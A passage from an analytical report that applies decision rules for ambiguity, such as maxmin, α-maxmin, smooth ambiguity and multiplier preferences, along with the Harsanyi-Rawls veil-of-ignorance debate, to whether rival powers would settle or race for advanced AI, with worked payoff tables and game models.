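RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water, energy and coastal planning among the method's uses. The closest precedent for a contest between states is *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016), which used the method to plan the mix of munitions the US military should hold. That problem is easier than the AI race in one respect, because planners can draw on long experience of wars and weapons.

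Work on AI policy has made little use of these methods. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Jeff Dominitz and Manski, covers minimax regret, but applies it to prediction and the choice of treatments rather than to racing. A post on the LessWrong forum, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, proposes robust decision making for AI, and its author reports seeing no computational modelling of this kind in the field.

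*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) comes closer to a regret analysis. It urges governments to prepare for a range of futures and to revise their assumptions when AI passes observable thresholds, such as completing software projects that take several weeks. It also recommends forecasting how AI development would change under different strategic and diplomatic choices. A regret analysis would need such forecasts and a value for each outcome.

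The doubtful settlement's regret is highest when the party would probably win the race and the rival would probably cheat. If inspections raised the lowest credible chance that the rival would keep its promise from 0.2 to 0.5, the settlement's highest average regret would fall from 2.77 to 1.82. An analyst could compare that improvement with the cost of the inspections without deciding how likely the rival was to cheat.

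The analyst would still have to decide which futures to include. A future in which a settlement leads to permanent tyranny could give settling the largest regret, and the case for racing would then depend on whether that future was plausible enough to include.

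## How much ambiguity aversion does it take to change the choice?

In the running example with linear utility, a party using maxmin accepts a guaranteed 20% of the total, while one using expected utility insists on half. Many cautious leaders probably fall somewhere in between. Several decision rules model such leaders, each with a parameter for how strongly the party dislikes ambiguity, so we can calculate how large that parameter must be before the party settles rather than races.

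Assume at first that both sides will certainly keep a settlement and that nobody loses control of AI.

### Mixing the worst case with the best

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring an option by a weighted mix of its worst and best outcomes. α-maxmin does the same with expected utilities. An option's value is

α × (lowest expected utility over the set of priors) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility over the set).

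At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 the party always assumes the most favourable prior. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) calls α a pessimism index and mentions another reading, in which α is the party's own probability that the ambiguity will resolve badly. The rule is easy to apply because, as *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out, it needs only the set of priors, with no weights or penalties on them.

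If utility is linear and the chance of winning is between 0.2 and 0.8, racing is worth about 0.8 − 0.6α of the total. The party therefore accepts an even split when α exceeds 0.5 and a 30% share when α exceeds about 0.83. The next table gives the smallest share a party would accept.

| α | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 26% | 1% |
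| 0.75 | 35% | 13% | 0.25% |
| 1 | 20% | 4% | 0.06% |

An α of 0.5 leads to the same choices as expected utility at even odds, but only because the range is symmetric around one half. A favourite that puts its chance of winning between 0.4 and 0.9 would need an α above 0.8 to accept an even split. Its rival, with a chance between 0.1 and 0.6, would accept one at any α above 0.2.

Under this rule, unlike maxmin, a party demands more when its best-case chance of winning rises. A party with linear utility and an α of 0.75 would raise its demand from 35% to about 39% if it learned that its chance might be as high as 0.95. The weaker side in a negotiation also holds out for more than it would under maxmin. If both sides put A's chance of winning between 0.5 and 0.9, a maxmin B would settle for little more than 10%. If both have an α of 0.75, B holds out for 20% and A for 60%.

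Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2002), in *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude*, give the rule a foundation in preferences. They keep all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except the one that makes people like hedging. A party *unambiguously* prefers one option to another if it still prefers the first when both are mixed with any third option in any proportion. They prove that exactly one closed and convex set of priors fits these preferences, meaning that the preferred option has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set.

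Ghirardato and colleagues interpret the set as the ambiguity that the party perceives, and the weight on the worst case as its reaction to that ambiguity. In their general result the weight can vary between options, and α-maxmin is the special case in which it is constant. Among parties that perceive the same ambiguity, a maxmin party is the most averse to it. Maxmin is therefore an extreme attitude, though they say people sometimes deny this.

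Separating perception from attitude is harder in a race with only two outcomes. A party with an α of 0.75 and a range from 0.2 to 0.8 values a claim on its own victory at 35% of the total, and a claim on its rival's victory at the same amount. A maxmin party with a range from 0.35 to 0.65 gives exactly the same values. An outside observer therefore can't tell from any bet on the race whether a leader has wide doubts and moderate pessimism or narrow doubts and complete pessimism. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) refers to an indeterminacy in α-maxmin as a known issue. A government adviser can still use the rule by estimating the range from evidence and then asking the leader how pessimistic to be about it.

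### Giving every prior some weight

α-maxmin looks only at the two ends of the range. The smooth ambiguity rule, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, uses every prior. The party calculates an option's expected utility under each prior, transforms the result with a function φ, and averages the transformed values using weights μ that reflect how plausible it finds each prior:

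*V*(*f*) = the μ-weighted average of φ(expected utility of *f* under *P*).

If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to expected utility with the average prior. If φ is concave, an unfavourable prior lowers the value by more than an equally favourable one raises it. The party then dislikes a spread of possible expected utilities much as a risk-averse person dislikes a spread of possible payoffs.

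A common choice is φ(*x*) = −e^(−*kx*)/*k*, where *k* is the coefficient of ambiguity aversion. Suppose losing has a utility of 0 and winning a utility of 1, and the party has linear utility and gives equal weight to winning chances of 0.2 and 0.8. The smallest share it accepts is

*s* = −(1/*k*) × ln[½(e^(−0.2*k*) + e^(−0.8*k*))].

The table compares this party with one that spreads its weight evenly over the whole range. To help interpret the coefficient, the last column shows the known chance of winning that someone with that coefficient would find as good as a bet on Ellsberg's unknown urn, if they thought every mix of red and black equally likely.

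| *k* | Smallest share, weight on 0.2 and 0.8 only | Smallest share, weight spread evenly | Known chance worth as much as the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 32% |
| 20 | 23% | 32% | 15% |
| Infinite | 20% | 20% | 0% |

Someone with a coefficient of 20 would swap a bet on the unknown urn for a bet on an urn with only 15 winning balls in 100, which seems extreme. Klibanoff and colleagues show that maxmin is the limit as the coefficient rises without bound, so anyone who finds 20 excessive has reason to doubt that maxmin describes ordinary caution.

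The weights matter almost as much as the coefficient. A party that puts weight only on the two ends of the range accepts a 30% share once its coefficient exceeds about 7. If it spreads its weight evenly across the range, the coefficient has to exceed about 28.

The exponential form also assumes constant ambiguity aversion, so adding the same amount of utility to every outcome never changes the choice. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (2026) cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido whose results contradict this assumption and suggest that aversion declines as people become better off. A logarithmic φ has that property. A party with a logarithmic φ and equal weight on 0.2 and 0.8 would demand 40% of the prize to settle. If it also had a base worth as much as the prize, which it kept whether it raced or settled, it would demand 47%. A rich state might therefore demand more than a poor one facing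 the same odds.

Klibanoff and colleagues see the separation of belief from attitude as the main advantage of their smooth rule. The rule represents belief with μ and attitude with φ, so an analyst can change one and hold the other fixed. The economist Larry Epstein challenged the rule in 2010 with thought experiments modelled on Ellsberg's. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the experiments pose no difficulty for it.

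A more practical worry is that the party has to supply μ. A leader who can't defend any single probability of winning may find it no easier to say how likely each candidate probability is to be correct.

### Penalising far-fetched priors

Maxmin with a range from 0.2 to 0.8 takes a 0.2 chance completely seriously and ignores a chance of 0.19. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace that sharp edge with a sliding penalty. Their rule scores an option by

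the minimum, over all priors *P*, of [expected utility under *P* + *c*(*P*)].

The penalty *c* is low for priors the party takes seriously and high for far-fetched ones. Adding it makes a far-fetched prior less likely to produce the minimum. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside the set and infinite outside it.

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed another special case, multiplier preferences, for people who have one working model but don't fully trust it. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy between *P* and the working model *Q*, which is the average of ln(*P*/*Q*) when *P* is true. It is zero when the two agree and grows as they differ more. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) uses relative entropy to limit the errors that a decision maker fears, and connects the approach to maxmin.

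Suppose the working model gives each side an even chance, θ is 1, and utility is linear on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Prior (chance of winning) | Expected utility of racing | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The total is lowest near 0.27, so the party accepts any share above 38%. A smaller θ reduces the penalty for pessimism. At θ = 0.5, the party accepts any share above 28%, and it takes a 30% share once θ falls below about 0.56. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that the rule approaches expected utility as θ grows without limit. As θ approaches zero, the smallest share the party would accept also approaches zero, whereas maxmin with a range from 0.2 to 0.8 has a floor at 20%.

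The multiplier rule fits the speaker in Ellsberg's dialogue who would trust his best estimate when the stakes are small. If the prize is a hundredth as large and θ stays at 1, the party demands 49.9% of it, almost the same share as under expected utility. Under maxmin and α-maxmin with linear utility, the party demands the same share whatever the stakes.

This difference arises because the variational rule weakens Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence. It requires only what *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) calls weak certainty independence: for a given mixing proportion, the preference can't depend on which sure outcome goes into the mixture. Changing the proportion changes the stakes, which may reverse the preference.

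In a race, this attitude is easy to mistake for risk aversion. The multiplier score of an option is −θ ln(average of e^(−*u*/θ) under *Q*), which ranks options exactly as expected utility would with a more concave utility function. A researcher couldn't tell the two attitudes apart from a leader's choice between racing and settling alone, and would also need to see the leader's choices over gambles with known odds. The economist Strzalecki gives axioms for the rule that connect its parameters to observable choices, so in principle a researcher could measure θ.

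### When attitude decides the matter

If a party with linear utility has priors that run from 0.2 to 0.8, ambiguity aversion can lower its demand from 50% to no lower than 20%. Logarithmic utility lowers the demand from 50% to 1% without any ambiguity aversion. Even square-root utility, which is much less concave, lowers it to 26%. To accept 26%, a party with linear utility would need an α of about 0.91, or a smooth ambiguity aversion coefficient of about 13 with all its weight on the priors 0.2 and 0.8.

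A party with logarithmic utility values an even split at 3.7 and racing at 3.2 at most, so it settles at any α. Its attitude to ambiguity changes the choice only for offers between about 0.06% and 16% of the total, and near-equal rivals are unlikely to make each other such offers. So when a guarantee is firm, the party settles mainly because its utility is concave. Ambiguity aversion matters mainly if the party's utility is close to linear or the offered share is small.

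But in the earlier example of a doubtful guarantee, where the rival might cheat, maxmin ranked preventive action first and expected utility ranked it last. The intermediate rules show how far a party has to move from expected utility towards maxmin before its choice changes. The smooth coefficients below assume equal weight on the two ends of each option's range, and a scale on which losing is 0 and winning is 1.

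| First choice | α-maxmin | Smooth rule |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | α below 0.89 | *k* below about 3 |
| Racing | α from 0.89 to 0.96 | *k* from about 3 to 19 |
| Prevention | α above 0.96 | *k* above about 19 |

Only parties close to complete pessimism rank prevention first, which makes the maxmin case for attacking look much weaker. But under the smooth rule, a moderate dislike of ambiguity is enough to make a party abandon the settlement and race, because the rule penalises a wide range of odds and the settlement's range, from 0.2 to 1, is wider than racing's.

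More ambiguity aversion can make a party less willing to settle. *Playing it Safe* (2023) explains how this happens under maxmin, where becoming more averse means adding priors to the set. If a new prior makes the apparently safe option look especially bad, the more averse party may choose an option that a less averse party considers riskier.

### Who chooses the priors?

All these switching points depend on the assumed range from 0.2 to 0.8, which is the hardest objection to using such rules. If a party with linear utility puts its chance of winning between *a* and *b*, it accepts a share *s* when

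α > (*b* − *s*) / (*b* − *a*).

No α makes the party accept 30% if the credible chances range from 0.4 to 0.6, but any α above 0.7 does if they range from 0 to 1. An adviser can therefore support racing by arguing for a narrow range, or settling by arguing for a wide one, without mentioning attitudes to ambiguity.

Ghirardato and colleagues, like Gilboa and Schmeidler, derive the set of priors from a person's choices, so their theorem doesn't determine how wide a leader's set *ought* to be.

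#### Expert disagreement

One way to choose the set of priors is to ask several experts and use their answers. Suppose four analysts put the chance of winning at 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A maxmin party with linear utility would accept a share as small as 40%. If a fifth analyst says 0.05, it would accept 5%. Under maxmin, consulting another expert can never make the party more demanding, since a new opinion either widens the range or leaves it unchanged. The smallest acceptable share falls less under the smooth rule, from 49% to 30% with equal weights and a coefficient of 5.

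The party could also give some experts less influence. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) models a decision maker whose reaction to disagreement depends on how credible the disagreeing experts are and whether they are the optimists or the pessimists. In one case, the decision maker ignores both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic expert because their opinions may be too extreme. If the party drops the highest and lowest of the five opinions above, it again demands 40%.

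Trimming the outlier is reasonable if that analyst is merely eccentric. But the analyst who says 0.05 may be the only one who knows that the rival has stolen the party's best model, and trimming would then remove the most valuable opinion. Agreement can also mislead, because five analysts who rely on the same faulty intelligence will produce a narrow range, and the party will think it faces little ambiguity.

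#### Distance from a reference model

Another approach starts with a reference model and includes every prior within a fixed statistical distance of it. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) applies this to military strategy. When several experts offer models, it uses an average of them, called a barycentre, as the reference.

If the reference gives even odds and relative entropy measures the distance, a limit of about 0.19 produces the range from 0.2 to 0.8. Halving the limit narrows the range to about 0.28–0.72, so a maxmin party's smallest acceptable share would be 28%. Doubling the limit widens the range to about 0.09–0.91, so that share would be 9%.

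Any particular limit is hard to defend. In the warfare framework, the limit expresses the decision maker's aversion to departing from the reference, which again mixes attitude with evidence. The same difficulty arises in planning experiments, where a definite estimate of the limit is unlikely to be available in advance in most cases, according to *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022).

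The best answer from economics is to use data to limit how much ambiguity aversion is reasonable. In *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, Hansen and Sargent use detection error probabilities, which measure how often a statistical test would confuse the model a party fears with the reference model. If a test could easily distinguish the two using the available data, the party has little reason to keep fearing the first.

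This method works for an economy with decades of statistics. If there were ten comparable past races, a test would confuse a 0.2 chance of winning with a 0.5 chance about 15% of the time. But the AI race has no comparable past races to draw on. Without data, the test would be wrong half the time, whatever chance of winning the party fears, so the method can't rule out any prior.

Relative entropy is also infinite for any prior that gives some chance to an outcome with zero probability in the reference model. If the reference model includes only winning and losing, any finite limit on relative entropy would therefore exclude loss of control.

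*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) reduces the dependence on a single reference model. Its decision maker starts with several models, each based on a theory, and surrounds them with a "protective belt" of nearby alternatives. In an AI race, one model might assume gradual progress and another a sudden leap. People using this approach have to state the theories behind their numbers, but they still have to choose those theories and decide how much to worry that all of them are wrong.

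#### Deciding without the full range

Sometimes a party needs to know only one end of the range of credible chances of winning. A maxmin party with linear utility and a firm offer of 30% has to decide only whether a chance below 30% is credible. With logarithmic utility and a firm offer of an even split, any α-maxmin party should settle unless it finds a chance above 0.925 credible. Experts who disagree widely about the race could still agree on whether either of these chances is credible.

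With the doubtful settlement, a much smaller change in the party's estimates reverses the choice. At an α of 0.75, settling scores 1.48 and racing scores 1.40. Racing scores higher if the party's worst-case estimate of the chance that the rival keeps its promise is 0.17 instead of 0.2, and neither a panel of experts nor a limit on relative entropy could justify either figure over the other.

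## What would the parties agree to before they knew who leads?

So far, each party has known which side it is on and has judged its options by its own chance of winning. Moral philosophers often ask what terms people would accept if they didn't know which position they would end up in, a condition John Rawls named the veil of ignorance. In a race for advanced AI, the nearest real equivalent is the period before anyone can tell who leads.

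### An equal chance of every position

The economist John Harsanyi used the idea before Rawls did. His papers *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) and *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) distinguish personal preferences from moral ones. A rich man who prefers capitalism because it made him rich has only a personal preference. To make a moral judgment, he must choose as though he had an equal chance of being in anyone's position.

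With *n* people, each place then has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected utility of a social arrangement is the average of everyone's utility. An expected-utility maximizer behind the veil therefore picks the arrangement with the highest average utility.

Suppose the two powers in the running example can choose between two settlements, both certain to be kept. One gives each side 5,000 units. The other gives more resources to whichever side can use them better, which raises the total to 12,000, but one side gets 9,000 and the other 3,000. Neither power knows which share it would get.

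| | Even settlement | Unequal settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Worst position | 5,000 units | 3,000 units |
| Value at equal chances, linear utility | 5,000 units | 6,000 units |
| Value at equal chances, logarithmic utility | 5,000 units | 5,196 units |

The unequal settlement has a much higher average utility than the even one if utility is linear, but only a slightly higher one if it is logarithmic. A party with logarithmic utility would switch to the even settlement if the smaller share fell below about 2,778 units.

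### Rawls's case for the worst position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls kept the veil of ignorance but objected to relying on probabilities that have no empirical evidence behind them. He accepted that people in complete ignorance should use equal probabilities if they use any. Without probabilities, he argued, they would judge each arrangement by the worst position in it. For a whole society, this leads to the difference principle, which ranks institutions by how well the least advantaged do under them.

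Maximin therefore picks the even settlement, and would still pick it if the alternative gave one side a million units and the other 4,999.

Rawls recommended maximin only under three conditions, which Gardiner later built on. The first, that nobody has reliable information about likelihoods, is met behind the veil. The second is that the parties care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum. This is true of a party with logarithmic utility, since going from 5,000 units to 9,000 adds only 0.26 to a utility of 3.7, but not of a party with linear utility. The third, that the rejected option has an unacceptable outcome, is not met, because even the smaller share of 3,000 units is 300 times what each side holds today.

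So under Rawls's conditions, maximin is the wrong rule for choosing between these two settlements. It is easier to defend for choosing between settling and racing, since the loser of a race is left with 1 unit. A party with logarithmic utility can use Rawls's conditions to justify settling, but not to justify insisting on equal shares.

With linear utility, someone behind Harsanyi's veil who judges by average utility would prefer the race to the even settlement by half a unit, the same margin as for a party with even odds.

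### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argues that it is irrational to let a very unlikely disaster determine a choice, as maximin does. In his example, someone in New York can take a tedious, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. Because the plane might crash, maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe flying is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.

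That objection is weaker when there are only two positions, because Harsanyi's own assumption gives each side a one-in-two chance of getting the smaller share, which is far higher than the chance of a plane crash.

He also argues, like Ramsey and Savage, that nobody can avoid using probabilities, because people's bets reveal them. Someone who chooses a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins over one that pays $100 if the candidate loses has implicitly put the candidate's chance of winning at one half or more. Similarly, he says, a person who follows maximin is treating the worst outcome as certain or nearly certain.

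The two settlements can test this claim in the way Ellsberg's urns tested Savage's axioms. Suppose the positions behind the veil are A and B, and the unequal settlement has two versions, one giving 9,000 units to A and 3,000 to B, and the other the reverse. A maximin party prefers the equal settlement, which gives each position 5,000, to both versions. If the party has probability *p* of being A and its utility is linear, the first version is worth 3,000 + 6,000*p* and the second 9,000 − 6,000*p*. These values add up to 12,000, and at least one is always 6,000 or more, so no single value of *p* makes both versions worse than 5,000. The same conclusion holds with logarithmic utility.

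Harsanyi would answer that such a party is irrational, because anyone who obeys a few compelling postulates must act as if they had probabilities. He quotes two of these postulates. One is that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z must also prefer X to Z, and the other is that a better prize must be preferred to a worse one at the same odds. Maxmin expected utility satisfies both, so the dispute is over the postulates he leaves out as more technical, which in Savage's version include the sure-thing principle.

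Rawls also thought a choice based on maximin would be easier for people to defend to their descendants. Harsanyi thought the opposite, since everyone except the worst-off could complain that their ancestors had given the worst-off too much weight. In the example, the side with the larger share under the unequal settlement would get 4,000 units less under the even one, and the other side would get 2,000 more.

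These complaints are the same as the regrets in the earlier sections, so minimax regret also favours the unequal settlement. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) treats the dispute as a choice without probabilities and lists minimax regret as one of four candidate rules, along with equal probabilities, maximin and Hurwicz's mix of the best and worst outcomes. Hurwicz's rule picks the even settlement only if the weight on the worst outcome is above two-thirds with linear utility, or above about 0.54 with logarithmic utility.

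In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) later wrote that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and he tried to defend the first without relying on the second. If he succeeded, the Chicago job example is no objection to maximin as a standard of fairness. But then not knowing who will win the AI race is no argument for equal shares either, and anyone who favors equal shares has to argue for them directly from fairness.

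In one of Harsanyi's counterexamples, a doctor has two patients and one dose of an antibiotic. Under the difference principle, the dose goes to a dying cancer patient instead of to someone it would restore to full health. Rawls also replied that maximin is meant for large institutions, not for small cases like this, and Harsanyi answered that a national health budget raises the same problem. A division of everything that advanced AI will produce is certainly large enough for Rawls's principle to apply, if the principle applies to states at all.

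### Between the average and the worst case

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, the philosopher Lara Buchak takes the intermediate view that people behind the veil would give extra weight to the worst-off but also consider others.

One simple rule is to put a weight *w* on the worst position and the rest on the average. With linear utility, the unequal settlement is worth 6,000 − 3,000*w* units, so the party prefers an equal split of 5,000 each once *w* exceeds one-third. With logarithmic utility, a weight of just 0.07 is enough.

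Ambiguity about the positions has the same effect. A maxmin party prefers the even settlement if the lowest chance it finds credible of getting the larger share is below one-third, or below about 0.465 with logarithmic utility. With the range from 0.2 to 0.8, it picks the even settlement in both cases. So for a party with logarithmic utility, the argument for the unequal settlement depends on treating the chances of getting the larger and smaller shares as almost equal.

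Another compromise is to maximize the average subject to a guaranteed floor. A floor of 2,000 units permits the unequal settlement and a floor of 4,000 forbids it, so the parties would end up arguing about how high to set the floor.

Grant, Kajii and colleagues question a different part of the argument, the observer's indifference between a lottery over who she will be and a lottery over what will happen to a particular person. They point out that this indifference requires ignoring both fairness and differences in people's attitudes to risk. Suppose one treaty gives the 9,000 units to the United States, while another gives them to the winner of a fair coin toss. Harsanyi's observer, with an equal chance of being either country, values the treaties the same, though only the second gives China a chance of the larger share. With logarithmic utility, each country would also prefer the coin toss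 to an even settlement, if the loser would accept the result.

### Are AI rivals behind a veil?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts Rawls's "thick" veil with a "thin" utilitarian one. Rawls's parties know general facts about economics and psychology but nothing about their own society, its history or their own values. Harsanyi's chooser knows all the facts about everyone except which person they are.

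American and Chinese leaders know much more about themselves than either theory allows. They know which country they lead, what they want and roughly how their AI programmes compare today. They don't know who will win, which is why Forethought calls their veil partial.

Rawls wanted a thick veil of ignorance because people who know they are in a strong position can bargain for better terms. A country that leads in chips today can do that even if nobody knows who will win the race. Rawls would therefore have had no reason to call a deal fair merely because the winner was still unknown.

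His parties also don't envy each other or want to be ahead for its own sake. Rivals in a race for dominance often do, sometimes because being behind is dangerous. A side with 9,000 units might use its three-to-one advantage to seize the other side's 3,000, so the smaller share is not a guaranteed minimum.

The answer also depends on who counts as a party. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so an even settlement gives each American about four times as much as each Chinese citizen. Someone with logarithmic utility and an equal chance of being any of these people would want China to have about 80% of the total. No American government is likely to sign a treaty with that split, and the partial veil gives it no reason to. People in other countries get nothing under either settlement, so if they count too, maximin ranks the two settlements equally.

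### Waiting until a leader emerges

Even a partial veil makes agreement easier, but only for a time. With logarithmic utility and a single agreed probability, Forethought finds that both sides accept an even split only while the odds are between about 0.08 and 0.92. It measures the gain from a deal by the surplus, which is the total minus the smallest amounts that the two sides would accept instead of racing:

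10,000 − 10^(4*p*) − 10^(4(1 − *p*)).

| Favourite's chance of winning | Smallest share it accepts | Surplus | Accepts an even split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 98% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 40% | 60% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 63% | 37% | No |
| 0.99 | 91% | 9% | No |

Both sides should expect the surplus to shrink, whatever the odds are today. If they update rationally on the same news, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow. The surplus is a concave function of *p*, so news that makes the odds more uneven reduces it by more than equally likely news in the other direction would increase it. Forethought concludes that both sides should want to sign early, even if one is already ahead.

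Suppose the favourite's chance is 0.8 today, and tomorrow's news will move it to 0.7 or 0.9 with equal probability. The surplus is 8,409 units today and 7,685 on average tomorrow. If the two sides always divide it evenly, on top of the least that each would accept, waiting looks like this:

| | Deal today | Deal tomorrow | Certainty equivalent of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 5,789 units | 5,308 or 6,989 units | 6,091 units |
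| Underdog | 4,211 units | 4,692 or 3,011 units | 3,759 units |

The favourite would rather wait, but the underdog can make it a better offer. If they sign today, with 6,150 units going to the favourite and 3,850 to the underdog, both do better than they would by waiting.

This supports Forethought's conclusion, but the fall in the surplus overstates how much the two sides lose by waiting. A deal signed tomorrow still divides 10,000 units, so they lose only certainty about the terms, which in this example is worth about 150 units to them, or 1.5% of the total. Delay causes a large loss mainly if it leads to no deal at all.

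If both parties have linear utility and agree on the odds, settling offers no surplus over racing, so learning who leads can't reduce it. But suppose two parties with linear utility follow the maxmin rule, each judging the race by its own worst-case odds. News that narrowed the range for one party's chance of winning from 0.2–0.8 to 0.7–0.8 would then cut the room for a deal from 60% of the total to 10%.

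Forethought also thinks that outsiders should hope for an early deal. If the parties agree on shares while their odds are nearly even, the shares will be more equal. The world then has at least two systems to compare, and there is less danger that one ruler imposes narrow values on everyone. Once the parties know who leads, threats and alternatives to a deal determine the terms, and the result need not be good for people overall.

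### Signing too early

The main argument for waiting is that people might sign before they are wise enough to, and later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. For example, when Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares of national wealth in the 1990s, most people sold them almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders ended up with enormous fortunes. Forethought distinguishes this kind of mistake from ordinary regret. A homeowner whose insured house never burns down has lost the premiums but made no mistake.

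Forethought's suggested safeguards include a cap on how much of the future anyone can sign away, perhaps 10% of each person's eventual claim. They also include a clause that cancels a deal if a later AI model, agreed on in advance, judges that the deal was badly conceived. Both are easier to imagine between individuals than between great powers. A state that had pulled ahead would have a strong incentive to call its treaty an early mistake, and Forethought admits that it is difficult to tell mistakes from mere regret. Under a cap, as under any partial settlement, whoever won the unsettled part might also seize the settled part.

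Forethought favours early deals between great powers over the other kinds it considers, though it expects them to be the hardest to achieve. This preference seems reasonable if the alternative is a race that leaves one side with nothing, but less so if the two sides could safely sign a year later.

### Would the rivals lift the veil themselves?

States can also pay to find out how strong they are. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) gives the example of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999, which were partly meant to show how aggressive Russian foreign policy could safely be. In the paper's model, one state makes another a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Before the offer arrives, the receiver can secretly pay to learn its own strength. If it refuses the offer, they go to war.

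When the receiver knows no more than the proposer, the proposer offers just enough to make accepting as good as fighting, and so keeps the whole gain from peace. But this offer also gives the receiver the strongest reason to investigate, because a party indifferent between accepting and refusing is most likely to change its decision after learning something new.

Their formulas apply to the running example, with a race in place of a war. Assume that utility is linear, each side gives up 5% of the total if they race, and the receiver's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. An uninformed receiver accepts 45%. At that offer, learning its true chance is worth 7.5% of the total. If the proposer is sure that the receiver has learned its strength, it offers only 25%, because an offer that a stronger receiver would accept would give away too much.

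| Cost of learning, as a share of the total | Chance that the receiver learns | Chance of a race |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8% | 100% | 83% |
| Just above 0.8% | 75% | 88% |
| 4% | 75% | 64% |
| Above 7.5% | 0% | 0% |

A race is most likely when the cost of learning is moderate, as Gibilisco and colleagues find in general. The proposer can't tell whether the receiver has investigated, so it sometimes makes the low offer to a receiver that hasn't and will refuse it. If the cost is so high that neither side investigates, they always reach a deal.

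For AI, the closest thing to a secret military exercise is a secret test of an unreleased AI system. Such tests cost very little compared with the prize, which puts the rivals in the first row of the table. But a test reveals much less than the model assumes. For the reasons Drexler gave, a state could test everything it had and still not know its chance of winning. The model also lets only one side learn and allows only one offer, whereas the United States and China can both run tests and keep negotiating.

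Its receiver is also an expected-utility maximizer with a single prior, so it faces risk rather than ambiguity. A maxmin receiver that finds every chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.8 credible would never pay to learn its true chance. In the worst case, it would learn that its chance was 0.2, accept the offer it would have accepted anyway, and lose what it paid to investigate. This receiver stays uninformed and avoids the race, but a proposer who knew its attitude could offer it barely more than 15% of the total, a third of what an uninformed expected-utility maximizer would get.

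## What happens when both sides are ambiguity averse?

So far, this report has mostly treated a party's chances of winning or of being betrayed as fixed before the party chooses, like the balls in Ellsberg's urn. But a rival may base its own choice on what it fears the party will do. If both sides are ambiguity averse, each also has to consider how caution will affect the other's behaviour.

### Two kinds of race

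Suppose each side either races or holds back, and neither sees the other's choice in time to respond. In the first game, each side wants to hold back only if the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this game Trust, Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, and game theorists call it an assurance game. The table shows one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the same.

| Assurance game | Rival holds back | Rival races |
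|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3.7 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

These payoffs are assumptions and use the running example's logarithmic scale. Mutual restraint is worth as much as an even settlement, and holding back alone is worth as much as losing the race. Racing alone brings dominance, but the costs of racing reduce its value from 4 to 3. A mutual race at even odds would be worth 2, but a one-in-six chance of loss of control reduces that to 1.

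Let *h* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3.7*h* and racing is worth 1 + 2*h*, so holding back is better when *h* is above about 0.59.

The other game is chicken, in which each side would most like to race while the other holds back, and the worst outcome is for both to race. In this version, a mutual race is so hurried that it has an even chance of ending in loss of control, which makes it worth −1.

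| Chicken | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3.7 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | −1 |

Racing is now worth 5*h* − 1, and is better than holding back when *h* is above about 0.77.

The next table assumes that the party finds every *h* from 0.5 to 0.9 credible in the assurance game, and every *h* from 0.7 to 0.95 in chicken.

| Game | Rule | Holding back | Racing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
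| Assurance | Expected utility at the midpoint | 2.59 | 2.40 | Hold back |
| Assurance | Maxmin | 1.85 | 2.00 | Race |
| Chicken | Expected utility at the midpoint | 3.05 | 3.13 | Race |
| Chicken | Maxmin | 2.59 | 2.50 | Hold back |

Ambiguity aversion makes the party race in the assurance game and hold back in chicken. In both games, the party is worse off if the rival races, whatever the party itself does, so maxmin judges both options by the lowest credible *h*, which gives more weight to their outcomes against a racing rival. In the assurance game, holding back alone is worse than a mutual race, so doubt about the rival is a reason to race. In chicken the mutual race is worse, so the same doubt is a reason to hold back.

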